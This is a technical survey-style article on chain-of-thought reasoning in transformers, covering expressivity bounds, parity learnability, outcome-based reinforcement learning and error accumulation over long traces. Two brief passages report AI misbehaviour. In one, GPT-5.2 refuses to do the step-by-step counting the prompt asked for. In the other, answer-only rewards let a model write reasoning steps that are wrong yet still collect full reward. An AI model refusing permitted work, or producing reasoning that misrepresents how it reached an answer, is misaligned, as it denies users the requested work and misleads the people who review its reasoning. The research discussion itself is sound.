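| Jiang and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | t | Exponential in t | Softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log t | log t | log log t | t | Softmax |

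In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, the values passed from layer to layer are −1, 0 or 1, so small rounding errors are easy to correct. The model stores cell numbers in binary and writes the head's position into the text at regular intervals. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10<sup>38</sup> tokens.

They also analyse summarised traces, in which the model writes for a while, ends the segment with a summary of the machine's tape, state and head position, and continues from that summary alone. The total token count still grows with the machine's running time, but the text the model reads grows only with the memory the machine uses. Many computations run for a long time in little memory, so the difference can be large. The dynamic scratchpad for program traces, which keeps only the current state, relies on the same idea.

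Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training transformers to solve hard Sudoku puzzles with a standard search method that tries a digit and backtracks if it fails. With summaries, a 6-layer model learned the method well. Without them, a model of the same size trained on traces of up to 16,384 tokens began to fail well before that length. Adding two layers solved the problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This better fits a theory in which the model's size has to grow with the length of the text than one in which its precision does, but the experiment covered only one task.

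A 12-layer model that uses summaries was trained only on Sudoku puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens to solve, yet it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each take 1 million to 9 million tokens. The search needs no more memory for a hard Sudoku than for an easy one, so the segments stayed as short as in training. A task whose memory needs grow with its difficulty would not have this advantage.

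### How short a trace can be

The simulations show that a certain number of steps is enough, but a shorter trace might also work. For parity, the obvious scratchpad records after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0), so the input 1 0 1 1 gives 1 1 0 1. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that if each attention head reads from only one position, the length of any trace for parity must grow at least in proportion to the input length n. The obvious scratchpad therefore can't be shortened by more than a constant factor in such models.

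An attention head reads only one bit at a time, but all the bits can influence which one it reads. Some tasks therefore need no written steps even though every bit matters. For example, a single head can check whether a list consists entirely of ones by searching it for a 0.

The proof builds on Hahn's argument about parity from the previous section. Once some well-chosen input bits are fixed, each vector in the model depends on at most c of the bits that are still free, where c does not grow with n. With H heads in each of L layers, fixing another c × H × L bits determines one written token, and fixing c × H × L × T bits determines all T of them. If T grows more slowly than n, a long input still has free bits after the whole trace and the answer are determined. Flipping one of those bits changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model is wrong on one of the two inputs.

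Amiri and colleagues extend the argument to all regular languages. Each one needs either no written steps or a trace that grows at least linearly with input length. Parity is the same as tracking two cups, since each 1 swaps them and each 0 leaves them alone. So under hard attention, tracking even two cups requires a linear trace, although a TC0 circuit can track four.

The number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers also grows at least linearly with n in this model, and Amiri and colleagues give a construction that comes within a logarithmic factor of this minimum. For long numbers, their construction takes far fewer steps than the method taught in school, which requires writing out about n² single-digit products.

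In one experiment, transformers were trained on parity problems of up to 500 bits, using traces that kept only every k-th entry of the running result. The models still succeeded when k was about 3 or less. A trace can therefore be a few times shorter than one that records every entry. This is consistent with the theorem, which leaves the constant factor open.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, use a different model of a transformer, the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It splits the text at an arbitrary point and limits how much information can cross. The later part receives a summary of a few bits, which the earlier part must prepare without knowing what follows, and can also look up a few individual tokens. If these amounts stay fixed, three tasks need a number of written tokens that grows at least linearly with the input:

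| Task | Question | Tokens that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Are there more ones than zeros? | n log n |
| Triplet matching | Do two earlier numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of m? | n |
| Reachability | Does a path lead from one point to another in a network of n points? | n² |

Some hard tasks don't need a long trace. For example, following a chain of k pointers through a list takes only k tokens, however long the list is.

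The BAPO and hard-attention results disagree about whether parity needs intermediate steps. In the BAPO model it needs none, because one bit passed from the earlier part of the input to the later part can record whether the earlier part had an odd number of ones. The model ignores how difficult that bit is to compute. Majority is hard in the BAPO model because the information passed on would have to include a count, which takes more bits as the input grows. But a transformer with averaging attention and log n bits of precision can compute majority in a single pass by comparing the share of ones with one half. Each lower bound therefore holds only for transformers with the bottleneck its theory assumes, and how closely these bounds fit real models is an empirical question.

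Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three tasks at sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 problems per size. With reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, accuracy quickly fell to chance. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and triplet problems, but its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75%. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the models needed far fewer tokens, and the number of tokens often levelled off.

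Tomlinson and colleagues also controlled how much GPT-5.2 wrote by turning off its internal reasoning and having it write its steps in the answer. With a limit of 50 or 100 words, the model recovered only part of the lost accuracy on triplet matching and reachability. A limit of 200 words was enough for near-perfect results even at size 101, so the model's internal reasoning had been longer than necessary.

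GPT-5.2 did worse on Majority. Counting the ones step by step would have solved the task, and the prompt asked for this, but the model often refused to count or gave a wrong total without showing the steps. Its high accuracy with internal reasoning suggests that it was able to count.

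## Why written steps make a task easier to learn

Written steps can help even with tasks that a transformer could do in one pass, because they make suitable weights easier to find during training. Theorists often study this with parity over hidden positions. A shallow network can compute the answer, but training on answers alone usually fails once there are more than a few bits.

### Parity over hidden positions

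A learner receives lists of d random bits, and each list has a label. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at k particular positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The positions are the same for every list, but the learner has to find them. For example, if there are eight bits and the hidden positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, the list 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 has 1, 1, 1 and 0 at those positions, so its label is 1.

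A learner that tries out different positions gets no sign of being close.

| Positions the learner uses | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 6, 7 (none right) | 50% |
| 2, 3, 5 (one missing) | 50% |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 (one wrong) | 50% |
| 2, 3, 5, 8 (all right) | 100% |

A prediction based on positions 2, 3 and 5 alone is correct when bit 8 is 0 and wrong when it is 1, so it is no better than a coin flip. The learner has to find all four positions at once, and there are 70 ways to choose four out of eight.

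Now suppose each training example also shows the running total after each hidden bit, with 1 for odd and 0 for even.

| Written token | What it depends on | Value for 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First total | Bit 2 | 1 |
| Second total | First total and bit 3 | 0 |
| Third total | Second total and bit 5 | 1 |
| Answer | Third total and bit 8 | 1 |

To learn the second total, the learner can combine the first total with each of the eight bits in turn. Bit 3 gives the right result every time and the others only half the time, so the learner can identify it before knowing anything about bits 5 and 8. This replaces one hard search with four easy ones, which have 4 × 8 = 32 candidates in all. With 32 hidden positions among 64 bits, there are 32 × 64 = 2,048 candidates, compared with about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible sets of positions.

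Neural networks do not try out sets of positions one by one. Training computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most reduce the average error, and moves the weights a little that way. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain why the gradient says almost nothing about the hidden positions. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. If there are N possible functions, the part of the gradient that depends on which one is correct has a variance of at most

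G² / N,

where G limits the size of the model's own gradients. For 32 positions out of 64, that part is typically less than a billionth of G, so small errors in the calculation can hide it.

The proof assumes that these errors take the most harmful form, and it covers only methods that learn from averages over many examples. Gaussian elimination instead treats each example as an equation. It can find the hidden positions from about d examples in about d³ operations, so the examples contain enough information.

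### Training with and without the totals

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that intermediate totals can make an exponential difference. Their hidden set contains half of the d bits, and the steps give the parity of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. With these steps in the training data, a simple recurrent network needs a number of updates that grows only polynomially with d. Without them, full gradient descent needs exponentially many. (Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can escape this limit if it starts from specially designed weights.)

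They then trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. With 32 bits and no steps, the model had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates, but with the steps it learned the task easily. Once a model's accuracy rose above chance, it soon became almost perfect, as one would expect of a task with no partial credit.

Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single large update from slightly more than d² examples, if those examples include the steps. Their model could already compute the parity of two bits, so training only had to find which two positions to attend to at each step. They also trained models more conventionally, comparing four methods on 100,000 examples of 64 bits. The table gives the results for 32 hidden positions.

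| Correct values used in training | What the model reads at each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Its own earlier outputs | No better than guessing |
| Every total | Its own earlier outputs | Totals improved, but the answer stayed at chance |
| Every total | The correct earlier totals | Solved |
| Every total | Its own outputs, with later levels switched off until earlier ones work | Solved one level at a time |

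The model in the first row ran on its own output 31 times, which gave it plenty of serial depth, but that alone did not help. The third method, called teacher forcing, is how developers normally train language models on existing text. With correct totals as input, the model can learn every step at the same time, whereas a model trained on its own early mistakes has nothing useful to build on.

A scratchpad can help with tasks that need serial depth by providing that depth and by giving training a target for each step. In Li and colleagues' experiment with rearrangements, the targets alone helped less than a full scratchpad.

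### How many tokens an answer depends on at once

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a general measure of this kind of difficulty, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that must be seen together before they reveal anything useful about the answer, given a count of how often each token occurs in the whole input. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set of positions S for which

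I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ 1 / n<sup>c</sup>

for some constant c. Here X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P for the counts, Y for the answer and n for the input length. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros has a globality of 0, because the counts of ones and zeros determine the answer. Finding the parity of four hidden bits out of eight has a globality of 4, because any three of those bits reveal nothing about the parity. If the model writes out the running totals, each new token depends on only two earlier ones, so the globality falls to 2.

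Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do better than chance at a task if and only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. They tested this by giving models a list of the links in a network that forms either two loops of n points or one loop of 2n points. The model must decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A model with 10 million parameters failed when n was 7 or more, even after 100,000 updates with 512 new examples each. Models with 25 and 85 million parameters also found the task much harder as n grew.

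On random networks, by contrast, a transformer reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 updates. Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it was using a shortcut, such as counting the links at each point, instead of following paths. The loop task rules out that shortcut because every point has the same number of links.

They proved one direction of the conjecture, that high globality prevents learning, for a variant of the loop task under technical assumptions about the model and its training. They also noted that the position labels or attention pattern could make some high-globality tasks learnable by directing the model's attention to the right tokens.

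### Agnostic, educated and inductive scratchpads

Abbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of scratchpad. With an agnostic scratchpad, training specifies only the final answer, and the model can write anything before it. With an educated scratchpad, the training data give every step. With an inductive scratchpad, the training data also give every step, but the model can read only the question and the latest state when it writes the next state.

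| Scratchpad | Can it learn the loop task? | Can it follow longer paths than in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | No, by a proof for the variant task | – |
| Educated | Yes | No |
| Inductive | Yes | Yes |

The proof for the agnostic scratchpad covers models that start from random weights. Extra tokens let such a model do more computation but provide no information about what to write in them.

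The educated scratchpad follows the links from one of the two points. Suppose the links are a→x, n→y, q→a, t→n, y→t and x→q, and the question is whether a is connected to t. The model writes a, x, q, a. It has returned to the start without reaching t, so the answer is no. At each step the model only has to find the next link, and the globality falls to 3.

To test whether models had learned a general rule, Abbe and colleagues kept the network at 24 points but changed the number of steps. The model had to take 6 steps in training to reach the target or return to its starting point, and 12 in the test. The model with the educated scratchpad soon became perfect on the training distribution but failed the test. It could read all its earlier steps and had apparently learned something specific to traces of the training length.

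The inductive scratchpad hides the earlier steps and renumbers the positions, so every step looks like the first one. Once the model has learned to get from one state to the next, it can repeat that for as long as necessary. This was enough for the model to handle the longer paths in the loop task. The dynamic scratchpad for program traces uses the same idea.

It also improved length generalisation on parity and addition. Models trained on parity with up to 30 bits still worked on 50 to 55 bits, depending on the run. For addition, one version put random spaces between the digits and generalised from 10 digits in training to 18 in testing. Another put random tokens in the input and shifted the numbers by one place at each step. It generalised from 4 digits to 26, but its input format was less natural.

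### What changes when the steps are hidden

The loop and parity results concern particular tasks, but Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved a much broader result for linear predictors. These very simple models choose each token by adding up weighted contributions from the tokens so far. A linear predictor cannot compute whether two bits differ in a single step. If it generates intermediate tokens and uses them as input, however, it can compute anything a Turing machine can compute efficiently, and training can find the weights if the data contain suitable intermediate tokens.

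Written steps shift the difficulty from the model to the traces, which someone has to supply. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity, and shows that reducing it can require more data or computation for training. For example, more powerful predictors can learn parity over n bits with about log n intermediate tokens instead of about n, but they need more data or computation to train. Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers using written steps. It did about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters.

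In Malach's theory, the model can use a different predictor for each step, so longer traces require more training examples. But a transformer uses the same weights at every step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case and compares learning from full traces with learning from questions and final answers alone. Both are judged by whether the model gets the final answer right.

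The comparison uses the VC dimension D, which measures how flexible a set of candidate rules is. D is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a rule for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A standard lemma limits the rules in such a set to at most (eM/D)<sup>D</sup> different patterns of answers on M inputs, where e ≈ 2.718. Suppose there are m training examples and each trace has T tokens of 0 or 1.

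- If the traces are visible, they contain mT places where the rule chose a token, so there are at most (emT/D)<sup>D</sup> behaviours to tell apart.
- If they are hidden, the learner has to allow for every text that might have come before the answer, up to 2<sup>T</sup> for each question. The limit becomes (em2<sup>T</sup>/D)<sup>D</sup>.

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of these limits, so it is proportional to D log T when the steps are visible and to D × T when they are hidden. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, log₂ T is about 10, while T is 1,000.

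In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) showed that with visible steps, the number of examples does not have to grow with the length of the trace, even by the factor log T. With hidden steps, it can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the set of rules. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that the result for visible steps requires a larger constant factor.

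These results may exaggerate the difference for real models, because real models' weights can take only finitely many values. Joshi and colleagues prove that for a finite set of F rules, a number of examples proportional to log F is enough whether or not the steps are visible. A model with P weights of 16 bits each has at most 2<sup>16P</sup> settings, so a number of examples proportional to P would be enough, regardless of the trace's length.

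Written steps can reduce the computation needed to find the right rule. Joshi and colleagues consider a rule that adds up weighted values of the last d bits and writes 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. If the steps are visible, every written bit gives one inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming can solve all the inequalities in polynomial time. If the steps are hidden, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the rule, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. This is because repeated use of the rule can imitate the threshold circuits from the earlier section on one-pass answers, and a method for learning such circuits efficiently from inputs and outputs alone would break well-known codes.

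Wies and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the whole class P of polynomial-time problems. If the training data include the value of every gate in a suitable circuit, a neural network can learn any of these problems efficiently. Without those values, some of the problems cannot be learned by any efficient algorithm, under similar assumptions.

### Learning steps from correct answers

Worked traces take a lot of effort to write, and many problems have none. Developers therefore have a model write its own traces and use the final answers to choose which ones to train it on. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, repeats this process. In each round, the model writes solutions to many problems, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest.

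Reinforcement learning on final answers also makes use of the failures. DeepSeek-R1 and many later reasoning models use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training compares their rewards. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the score for answer k as, apart from a tiny constant,

A<sub>k</sub> = (r<sub>k</sub> − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards).

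If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, even those in good steps. If all eight answers are right or wrong together, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

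Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show how reinforcement learning after next-token prediction can make a model that rarely writes out steps do so regularly. They trained transformers to find the parity of all the bits in a list. A share p of the training examples included the running totals, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to write out the totals with probability p, and when they did, they answered correctly. Otherwise they guessed and were right half the time.

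If a program now keeps only the correct answers, all the long ones survive but only half of the short ones. The share of long answers in the next round of training is therefore

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

Starting from 5%, the share p rises to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and 45.7%. Once p is above one third, the model also writes out the totals when it always picks the most likely next token. This explains why answers get longer during reinforcement learning even though the reward does not include length.

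With 50 bits and p = 25%, the models were still guessing after about 10 million examples of ordinary training, but reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100% almost at once. In a more realistic test, Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems of which only 5% included the working. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched and then surpassed a model trained on the working for every problem. But reinforcement learning helps only if the model already writes out the working some of the time. When 10% of the examples for seven-digit multiplication included the working, the models never learned to use it in ordinary training, and reinforcement learning did not help.

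The parity results also raise a doubt about the globality conjecture. Tsilivis and colleagues computed parity over all the input bits, so the number of ones determines the answer and the globality is 0. Yet their models did not learn to give the answer directly. This does not refute the conjecture, because their models differ from those it covers and had limited training, but low globality may not be enough to make a task learnable in practice.

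### When a reward for the answer finds useful steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a condition for each individual step. They assume that the model already has the necessary skills and has to learn which one to use at each point. Their task-advantage ratio is

ρ = P(correct answer if the model takes this step) / P(correct answer if it does not).

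Training makes the step more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the right step has a clear advantage at every point, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

For parity over hidden positions, a model that starts with random choices has almost no advantage to learn from. Including the right bit helps only if every other choice is also right, so ρ exceeds 1 by 1/2<sup>d−1</sup>, or about two parts in 10<sup>15</sup> for 50 bits. The advantage is larger in many ordinary problems, where a model can recover from mistakes. If it can recover from any given mistake 80% of the time, avoiding the mistake gives a ratio of at least 1/0.8 = 1.25, however long the solution is.

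Training can also settle on the wrong steps. In one of Barzilai and colleagues' examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two tokens, each a 1 or a 2. The checker accepts "1 1" after either prompt but "2 2" only after a 1. If the model writes 1 with probability p each time, starting with a 1 succeeds with probability p and starting with a 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio is

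ρ = 2p / (1 − p),

which is above 1 only if p is more than one third. A model that starts below that level learns to write "2 2" every time and stays at 50%, although a perfect strategy exists and is just as simple.

This may help explain why results depend so much on the starting model. Barzilai and colleagues also cite Yue and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning often improved accuracy when a model had only a few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the original model often did better, which suggests that training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

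The choice of training problems matters too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the input describes two separate chains of points, and the model must find the end of the chain containing a given starting point. The model can write one point after another, and it receives a reward if it reaches the correct end first. At the start of training, it is somewhat more likely to step forward than backward, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain.

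If the starting point is close to the end, a few forward steps usually earn the reward, so training reinforces them. If it is far away, the model will almost certainly jump between chains before it gets there, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. It then earns the reward about half the time, whatever it does at any one step. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain in polynomial time if enough of the training problems are short, and that it can then follow longer chains too. If all the problems are long, the transformer stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

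The loop task has no easy examples either, since the two points are always n links apart or in different loops. This may be partly why an agnostic scratchpad fails on that task while outcome rewards work in Ran-Milo and colleagues' setting. The other difference is that their model starts with a slight preference for stepping forward, as a pre-trained model might, rather than with random weights.

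A similar pattern appeared in larger models on systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. Complexity here means how much reasoning a problem requires.

| Model | Complexity of training problems | Test complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
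| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
| Model pre-trained on simpler worked examples | 20 only | 20 | 43.2% |
| Model pre-trained on simpler worked examples | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.8% |
| Model pre-trained on simpler worked examples | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.7% |

Qwen did much better on the hardest problems after training on easier ones than after training only on problems like those in the test. But training only on very simple problems also failed.

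In the chain task, a model gets the same reward whether it goes straight to the right end or wanders back and forth for a long time first. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, training still favours the direct route. On a version of the equations with a single chain of variables, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back and then computed the values forward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines the correctness of the written reasoning separately from that of the answer and rewards only a correct answer. The written steps therefore don't have to be correct for the model to earn the reward. For example, a model could solve the parity puzzle by writing 0 for odd and 1 for even in every running total, then flipping the last one to get the answer. A reader would think every total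 was wrong, but the model would earn full reward. Developers can also reward individual steps, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls process rewards, but then they need a reliable way to judge each step.

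## How errors build up over long traces

Even a model that has learned to write useful steps can get one wrong, and a longer trace gives it more chances to do so. The simplest estimate assumes that every step is correct with the same probability p, regardless of the others, and that one mistake spoils the answer. A trace of n steps is then fully correct with probability p<sup>n</sup>. With 99.9% accuracy per step and 1,000 steps, that is

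0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for the number of steps. A model achieves a success rate of s on traces of up to

H = ln s / ln p

steps. For a success rate of 50%, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. On a test made up of single steps, the last two models would look almost identical, although one can work ten times as long as the other. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore give a false impression of slowing progress.

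### What the estimate leaves out

A model can sometimes recover from a mistake. Suppose a correct trace goes wrong at the next step with probability ε, and a wrong one returns to the correct value with probability c. The share of traces with the correct value after n steps is then

s<sub>n</sub> = (1 − ε) s<sub>n−1</sub> + c (1 − s<sub>n−1</sub>),

which levels off at c / (c + ε) instead of falling to zero. If ε is 0.1% and c is 0.9%, at least 90% of traces have the correct value at any point, however long they are. Without recovery, only about one trace in 22,000 would get through 10,000 steps.

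The formula is based on one in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), where c is the chance of reaching the right value by luck. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε and conclude that long traces almost always fail. The assumption is reasonable for a model that carries a wrong digit into the next column, but less so for a reasoning model that goes back and checks its work.

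Errors can also become more likely as a trace goes on. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, use an error rate that rises steadily with the number of steps taken. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they fitted a rate of 2% plus 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of an error-free trace of m steps is then at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.001 × m(m + 1)/2),

which falls to 50% at about 22 steps. With a constant rate of 2%, that would take about 34 steps. Finally, the model reads its own wrong steps as it continues, so one mistake can lead to others.

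### Multiplication and logic puzzles in 2023

Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the highest sum. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. They also fine-tuned GPT-3, using about 1.8 million questions for multiplication alone. It was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen and failed on larger ones, whether it trained on bare answers or full scratchpads.

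Dziri and colleagues then compared each value in the scratchpads with the correct calculation. In 7 × 49, writing 7 × 9 = 65 is a local error. If the model does everything else correctly and gets 345, that result is a propagation error. If it writes the correct answer, 343, even though its own steps lead to 345, that is a restoration error. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. They took this as a sign that models can perform single steps but cannot combine them. However, a few local errors early in a long calculation would produce the same pattern, because each one affects many later values.

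When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working with at least one error. Partial calculations from problems it solved correctly also appeared more often in the training data than partial calculations from problems it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were largely matching patterns, and that asking for written steps could not solve the problem. Later successes with long multiplication, described above, suggest that this conclusion was too pessimistic.

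### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

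On the easiest puzzles, models without reasoning matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain point every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were well below their token limits. Including the solution method in the prompt made hardly any difference.

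Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. Listing the moves takes about 10 tokens each, so 13 disks require about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. Some models had written that the pattern continues and that they would stop there to keep the answer short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, yet the study counted these cases as failures.

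Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would take about 330,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials. Also, a correct program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out all the moves itself.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles and the unsolvable River Crossing cases, but many failures remained. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model reached any token limit. In River Crossing, errors appeared with as few as three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

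In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long outputs, but the model still struggled with about eight disks or more. In River Crossing, longer solutions were not always harder to find. The model reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, while the hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few sequences that work.

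Output limits explain some failures on the largest puzzles, but not those at eight disks. A constant error rate does not explain the eight-disk failures either, and individual moves seem to have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. If half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 40 at a constant rate, that rate would be about 1.7% per move, and models would solve the five-disk puzzle only 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The same model made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle before its first mistake, but fewer than 50 in the twelve-disk one.

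### Long runs of simple steps

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. But without reasoning, even the best of the small and medium-sized models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

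Accuracy on individual turns also fell. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so the length of the text was not what lowered their accuracy. They did worse as the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It may come from training on next-token prediction, which teaches models to continue a text in keeping with what came before.

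Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers when reasoning about a new turn. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning.

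In another test, Sinha and colleagues had models add up the numbers assigned to a list of words in a single reply, and measured the longest list for which each model was still right at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple estimate, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in 1,900. However, the test measures reliability more than serial depth, because a model could add the numbers in pairs rather than one after another.

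### A horizon of 19 to 31 steps

Guo and colleagues found a much lower limit. In their main test, the model has to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours, and the difficulty is the smallest number of swaps needed. They tested twelve models, the newest from late 2025. Accuracy fell to 50% at 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. The table shows results for puzzles that need more than 20 swaps.

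| Model | Reasoning alone | Told the number of swaps | With a solver | Swaps at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 22.1% | 78.3% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 34.2% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 93.6% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 45.9% | 93.1% | 29 |
| Range for all twelve | 17–42% | – | 76–94% | 19–31 |

The solver finds the whole answer by search, so the model only has to pass on the puzzle and copy the result. As with running code in an interpreter, the gain is large but does not show which part of the task was difficult for the models, which had to both choose the swaps and keep track of the order. Guo and colleagues also compared the arrangements the models wrote down with those the models' swaps would produce. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap fell from 0.83 at 5 swaps to 0.04 at 50, which suggests that the models lost track of the order.

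Guo and colleagues attribute the limit to the transformer's architecture. They argue that as the trace grows, attention spreads over more tokens and picks out the current state less clearly. As evidence, they report that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 traces of the shortest possible length raised its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But they calculate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors.

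The earlier experiment with program traces is also evidence against a fixed architectural limit. With far more training data and a scratchpad that kept only the current state, the same base model made over 14,000 correct predictions in a row. That task was easier in that the code determined each step, but the model clearly can track a state for more than 20 steps.

### A million moves without an error

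Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). For every move, they made at least three separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, instead of having a model write one long trace. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. A conventional program then passed the new position to the calls for the next move. The model never saw the rest of the history, and its error rate per move stayed about the same however many disks there were.

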